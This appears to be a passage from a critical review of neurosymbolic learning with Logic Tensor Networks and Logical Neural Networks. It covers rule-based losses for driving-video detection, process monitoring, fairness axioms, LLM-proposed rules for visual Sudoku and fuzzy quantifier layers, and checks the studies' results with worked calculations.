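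These scores measure accuracy, not compliance with the rules. Among the six detectors Giunchiglia and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones didn't break fewer rules. The researchers also corrected the outputs to guarantee compliance. Their best system, which combined this correction with a rule-based loss, never broke a rule and had a precision of 31.81, compared with 30.78 for the same detector without rules.

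*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applies the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses to a larger set of driving videos that includes scenes from San Francisco and Phoenix. The rules made training about 2.75 times slower.

### Business processes and the need to prune rules

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* describes a system that predicts the outcome of a case from its first few events. Its rules concern the order of steps, the time between them, and attributes of the case. For example, a rule could be that an elderly patient who gets no antibiotics within two hours of an operation will have complications. The rules come from domain experts or from software that looks for patterns in past cases.

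The study used four event logs: one about hospital patients with sepsis, two about loan applications (BPIC2012 and BPIC2017) and one about traffic fines. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for versions built on the same kind of recurrent network.

| Log | Ordinary network | LTN, labels only | LTN, labels and all rules | Two-stage LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6 | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
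| BPIC2012 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| BPIC2017 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 66.9 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

Adding all the rules at once made the predictions worse on every log, and much worse on the sepsis log. LTN maximises the satisfaction of the whole knowledge base, and the labels supply only two of its axioms, one for positive cases and one for negative ones. With 18 rules added, those two would be a tenth of the axioms. A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything useful. For example, it can make a rule that ends in "will have complications" completely true by predicting complications for everyone.

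The two-stage version limits this in three steps:

1. Train for five passes through the data with a weight of 0.8 on the label axioms and 0.2 on the rules.
2. Score each rule on validation cases, and drop the rules whose score is below a threshold.
3. Train for another 50 passes with the rules that remain.

A rule's score depends on the mean and the variance of its truth degree across cases:

score = mean × e^(−λ × variance)

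With λ = 1, a rule with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.89, and one with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04 scores 0.58. The mean usually matters more than the variance, because the study sets λ to 1 or 2 and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25.

This procedure removes rules that disagree with what the network has learned from the labels, but it can't recognise a useless rule. If a rule's condition is never met, its truth degree is always 1 and it gets the highest possible score. The procedure could also drop a mandatory rule that people often broke in the past, although the paper gives mandatory rules as a main reason for adding logic. The comparison changes the weights and the pruning together, so much of the improvement could come from the weights alone.

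A second test used more cases that follow the rules. For sepsis, they made up 4% of the training data but 32.3% of the test data. The two-stage LTN had an F1 score of 90.0, compared with 73.3 for the ordinary network. The test favours the rules by design, because the rules and the labels agree in the added cases. The study reports accuracy and F1 scores throughout, but not how often the predictions broke a rule.

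### Questioning a trained network

Rules can also be used to query an existing network. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) does this with GoogLeNet, an image classifier that has an output for "zebra" but none for "striped" or "member of the horse family". For each of these concepts, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained a probe, a small linear classifier that detects the concept from the network's internal activations. They used 150 images that showed the concept and 150 that did not. LTN treats each probe as a predicate.

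They could then query the network with formulas. The formula "Every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth degree of 0.98 over 3,000 images. It fails for the quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, which the network classified as a zebra.

To separate quaggas from zebras, a user can add the rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The rule's satisfaction level was 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after five iterations, when the truth degree of "zebra" for the quagga picture was 0.08. "Striped member of the horse family" still had a truth degree of 0.97 for that picture, so the network had not satisfied the rule by no longer detecting stripes.

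The experiment therefore measured compliance directly, which the driving and business studies mostly did not. But Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report whether the retrained network still recognised real zebras, or whether its accuracy on other animals changed.

### Fairness as an axiom

The same cycle of querying and retraining can address unequal treatment. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, used it on three datasets for predicting income, credit risk and repeat offending. For credit, the cycle works as follows:

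1. Train a network to predict who will default on a loan.
2. Look for signs of unequal treatment by gender, with logical queries and with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction.
3. Sort the women and the men separately into classes according to the risk that the network assigns to them.
4. Query whether women and men in corresponding classes get the same prediction.
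5. If they don't, add this requirement as an axiom and continue training from the saved parameters.
6. Query the network again, and repeat the cycle until the user accepts the result.

The survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) reports five subgroups for the queries and a clear disparity between the protected and unprotected groups before the axioms were added. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the retrained networks met fairness measures and still classified as well as the best existing methods.

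A later paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, writes the query out:

∀x ∀y: Risk(x) = Risk(y) → (G(x) ↔ G(y))

Here x and y come from different groups, G is the network's prediction, and ↔ means that two statements have the same truth value. According to the paper, if LTN uses an average for "for all", both groups should default equally often on average. That is correct if LTN averages the predictions within each group and compares the two averages. But the formula as written compares every woman with every man, which is a different requirement.

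Suppose the network predicts default for 30% of the women and 30% of the men in one risk class. A woman and a man then get the same prediction in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of pairs. If it instead predicts default for 10% of the women and 20% of the men, the predictions match in 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74% of pairs. The network therefore satisfies the axiom better with unequal rates. The formula rewards giving everyone in a risk class the same prediction, so it produces equal rates only if nearly everyone in the class gets the same prediction.

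The logic makes it easy to replace one definition of fairness with another, but the user also has to decide which is appropriate. In *A neurosymbolic approach to counterfactual fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues use LTN for a different definition, which requires that the prediction for a person stay the same if only a protected attribute, such as gender, had been different.

### Restricting decisions with LNN

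A Logical Neural Network (LNN) keeps its formulas after training, so it can in principle restrict a decision as it is made. Riegel and colleagues suggest it could replace decision trees and logistic regression where explanations are required, but their experiments on smokers, a university ontology and a library of theorems didn't test this.

Suppose an LNN contains the rule "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not prescribe it", and the rule is completely true. If the allergy has a lower bound of 0.6, "do not prescribe" also has a lower bound of 0.6, so "prescribe" can't be truer than 0.4. But if the patient's record doesn't mention allergies, LNN's open-world assumption leaves the allergy at [0, 1], and the rule puts no limit on "prescribe". A system that blocks only actions that LNN proves to be dangerous would therefore allow the prescription. To be safe, it would have to require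 proof that the patient isn't allergic.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions from rewards, is an obvious setting for such rules. *Three Pathways*, the source of the earlier example about cold and rainy weather, is about readable networks for reinforcement learning. In Sulc and Naddour's budget negotiation, the truth bounds identified the saboteur but did not restrict its actions, so this use is closer to monitoring than to control.

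### Language models that propose rules

Someone has to write the rules for every new task, and language models may be able to do part of this work. Afshari, Basci and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Verify-Revise*, combined a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, with an LTN. The task is to judge whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid is valid when each cell contains a picture instead of a number. The system repeats three steps:

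1. The vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, looks at three labelled grids and proposes a rule in first-order logic.
2. A program turns the rule into an LTN and trains an image network with it.
3. If the score is too low or the formula has a syntax error, the program adds the result to the next prompt, and the model proposes another rule.

The model found a correct rule after 19 attempts for grids of digits, 13 for letters and 9 for Japanese characters. The rule is that two different cells in the same row, column or block can't have the same value. For pictures of clothing, it had found a rule covering only part of this constraint when it reached the limit of 20 attempts.

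The task was easier than discovering a rule from scratch because the prompt supplied the five predicates "same row", "same column", "same block", "same location" and "same value", and the model only had to combine them. The loop also used the test set to decide when a rule was good enough. The required score was 0.95, but Afshari and colleagues counted the rule for letters, which scored 0.90, as a success.

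They then tested the rule on ten other sets of grids. The score below is the probability that the system rates a valid grid above a corrupted one.

| Method | Digits | Letters | Japanese characters | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuPSL | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Best earlier LTN | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Afshari and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The gain over the earlier LTN is large only for letters. Both systems use logically equivalent rules, so the rule can't explain the gain. Afshari and colleagues attribute it to a longer search for good training settings and to a different grounding of "same value". The earlier system compared the network's predictions of which letter each picture shows. The new one compares the pictures' internal representations, so it can match two pictures of the same letter without identifying the letter.

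Rinaldi and Serafini cite other combinations of LTN with language models, including one that detects whether a text is for or against a position and one that checks offers in public procurement.

### Fuzzy logic inside a language model

Fuzzy operators can also be part of a language model. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) presents an output layer for expressions of quantity such as "few", "some" and "most". The layer uses the product operator in a similar way, although it is neither an LTN nor an LNN. It estimates a proportion between 0 and 1, then chooses from eight expressions, each with a typical proportion that training can adjust.

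After training, "most" has a typical proportion of about 0.78. For "most of most students", the layer multiplies 0.78 by 0.78 and gets 0.61, which is closer to "some" than to "most". The layer's design also guarantees that a higher proportion never leads to a lower expression, but this guarantee doesn't cover the ordinary classifier that runs beside the layer.

Zhang and Alanwar trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single expressions and tested it on 900 nested ones. The model with the fuzzy layer got 31.2% right, compared with 25.4% for a fine-tuned model with the same multiplication added afterwards and 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. These scores are low, since guessing among eight expressions would give 12.5%. The first two systems were scored against different answer keys, each derived from the system's own typical proportions. With a common key, they scored 31.5% and 27.8%. All the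 language models in the study date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

Built-in knowledge can make up for missing training examples, but it adds little when a network has many. On single expressions, the layer changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.9 points when the model had all the training data, but raised it by 11.7 to 16.5 points with 64 examples or fewer. The driving rules also helped less when labels were plentiful, as did the business rules on the largest logs.

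### Who writes the rules, and what happens when one is wrong

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the driving rules by hand. They removed rules that followed from others, and then removed every rule that any label in the dataset broke. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped a true rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect labels broke it. This made the rules consistent with the data, but it discarded a rule that had just revealed errors in the labels. Writing the 243 rules took very little work compared with annotating the videos.

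In the business study, translating a rule into logic could introduce an error. In one example, the original observation is that complications decrease when patients get antibiotics within two hours of surgery, but the formula states that these patients have no complications. Its variable also covers only patients from the positive class, who did have complications, so the formula contradicts the label of every patient who meets its condition.

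The effect of a wrong rule, such as the chair rule that overlooks legs, is easier to limit in a training loss than in a layer that corrects outputs. In the loss, more labels or a lower weight on the rule can reduce its effect, as in the two-stage LTN.

Learning rules from data avoids mistakes in writing them by hand, but people can misinterpret the learned rules. *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (Bartl, Innerebner and Lex, 2025) describes a small fuzzy network trained to recommend films. It learns weighted "and" rules from conditions that the designers define in advance. On artificial data, the network recovered the three rules that the researchers had used to generate the data, and gave almost no weight to the irrelevant condition that the user likes cookies. A decision tree and a classical rule learner also recovered the rules.

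One rule learned from a million real film ratings was, in simplified form, "recommend a film if its average rating is high and many people have rated it". The rule revealed a bias towards popular films in the data. But the simplified form leaves out every condition with a weight below 0.1, which is 77 of the 80 conditions. In this network, a condition with truth degree a and weight w multiplies the rule's truth degree by 1 − w(1 − a). If the 77 conditions each had a weight of 0.05 and were all false for a film, together they would multiply the rule's truth degree by 0.95⁷⁷, or about 0.02. The film could then meet both conditions shown to the user and still get almost no support from the rule.
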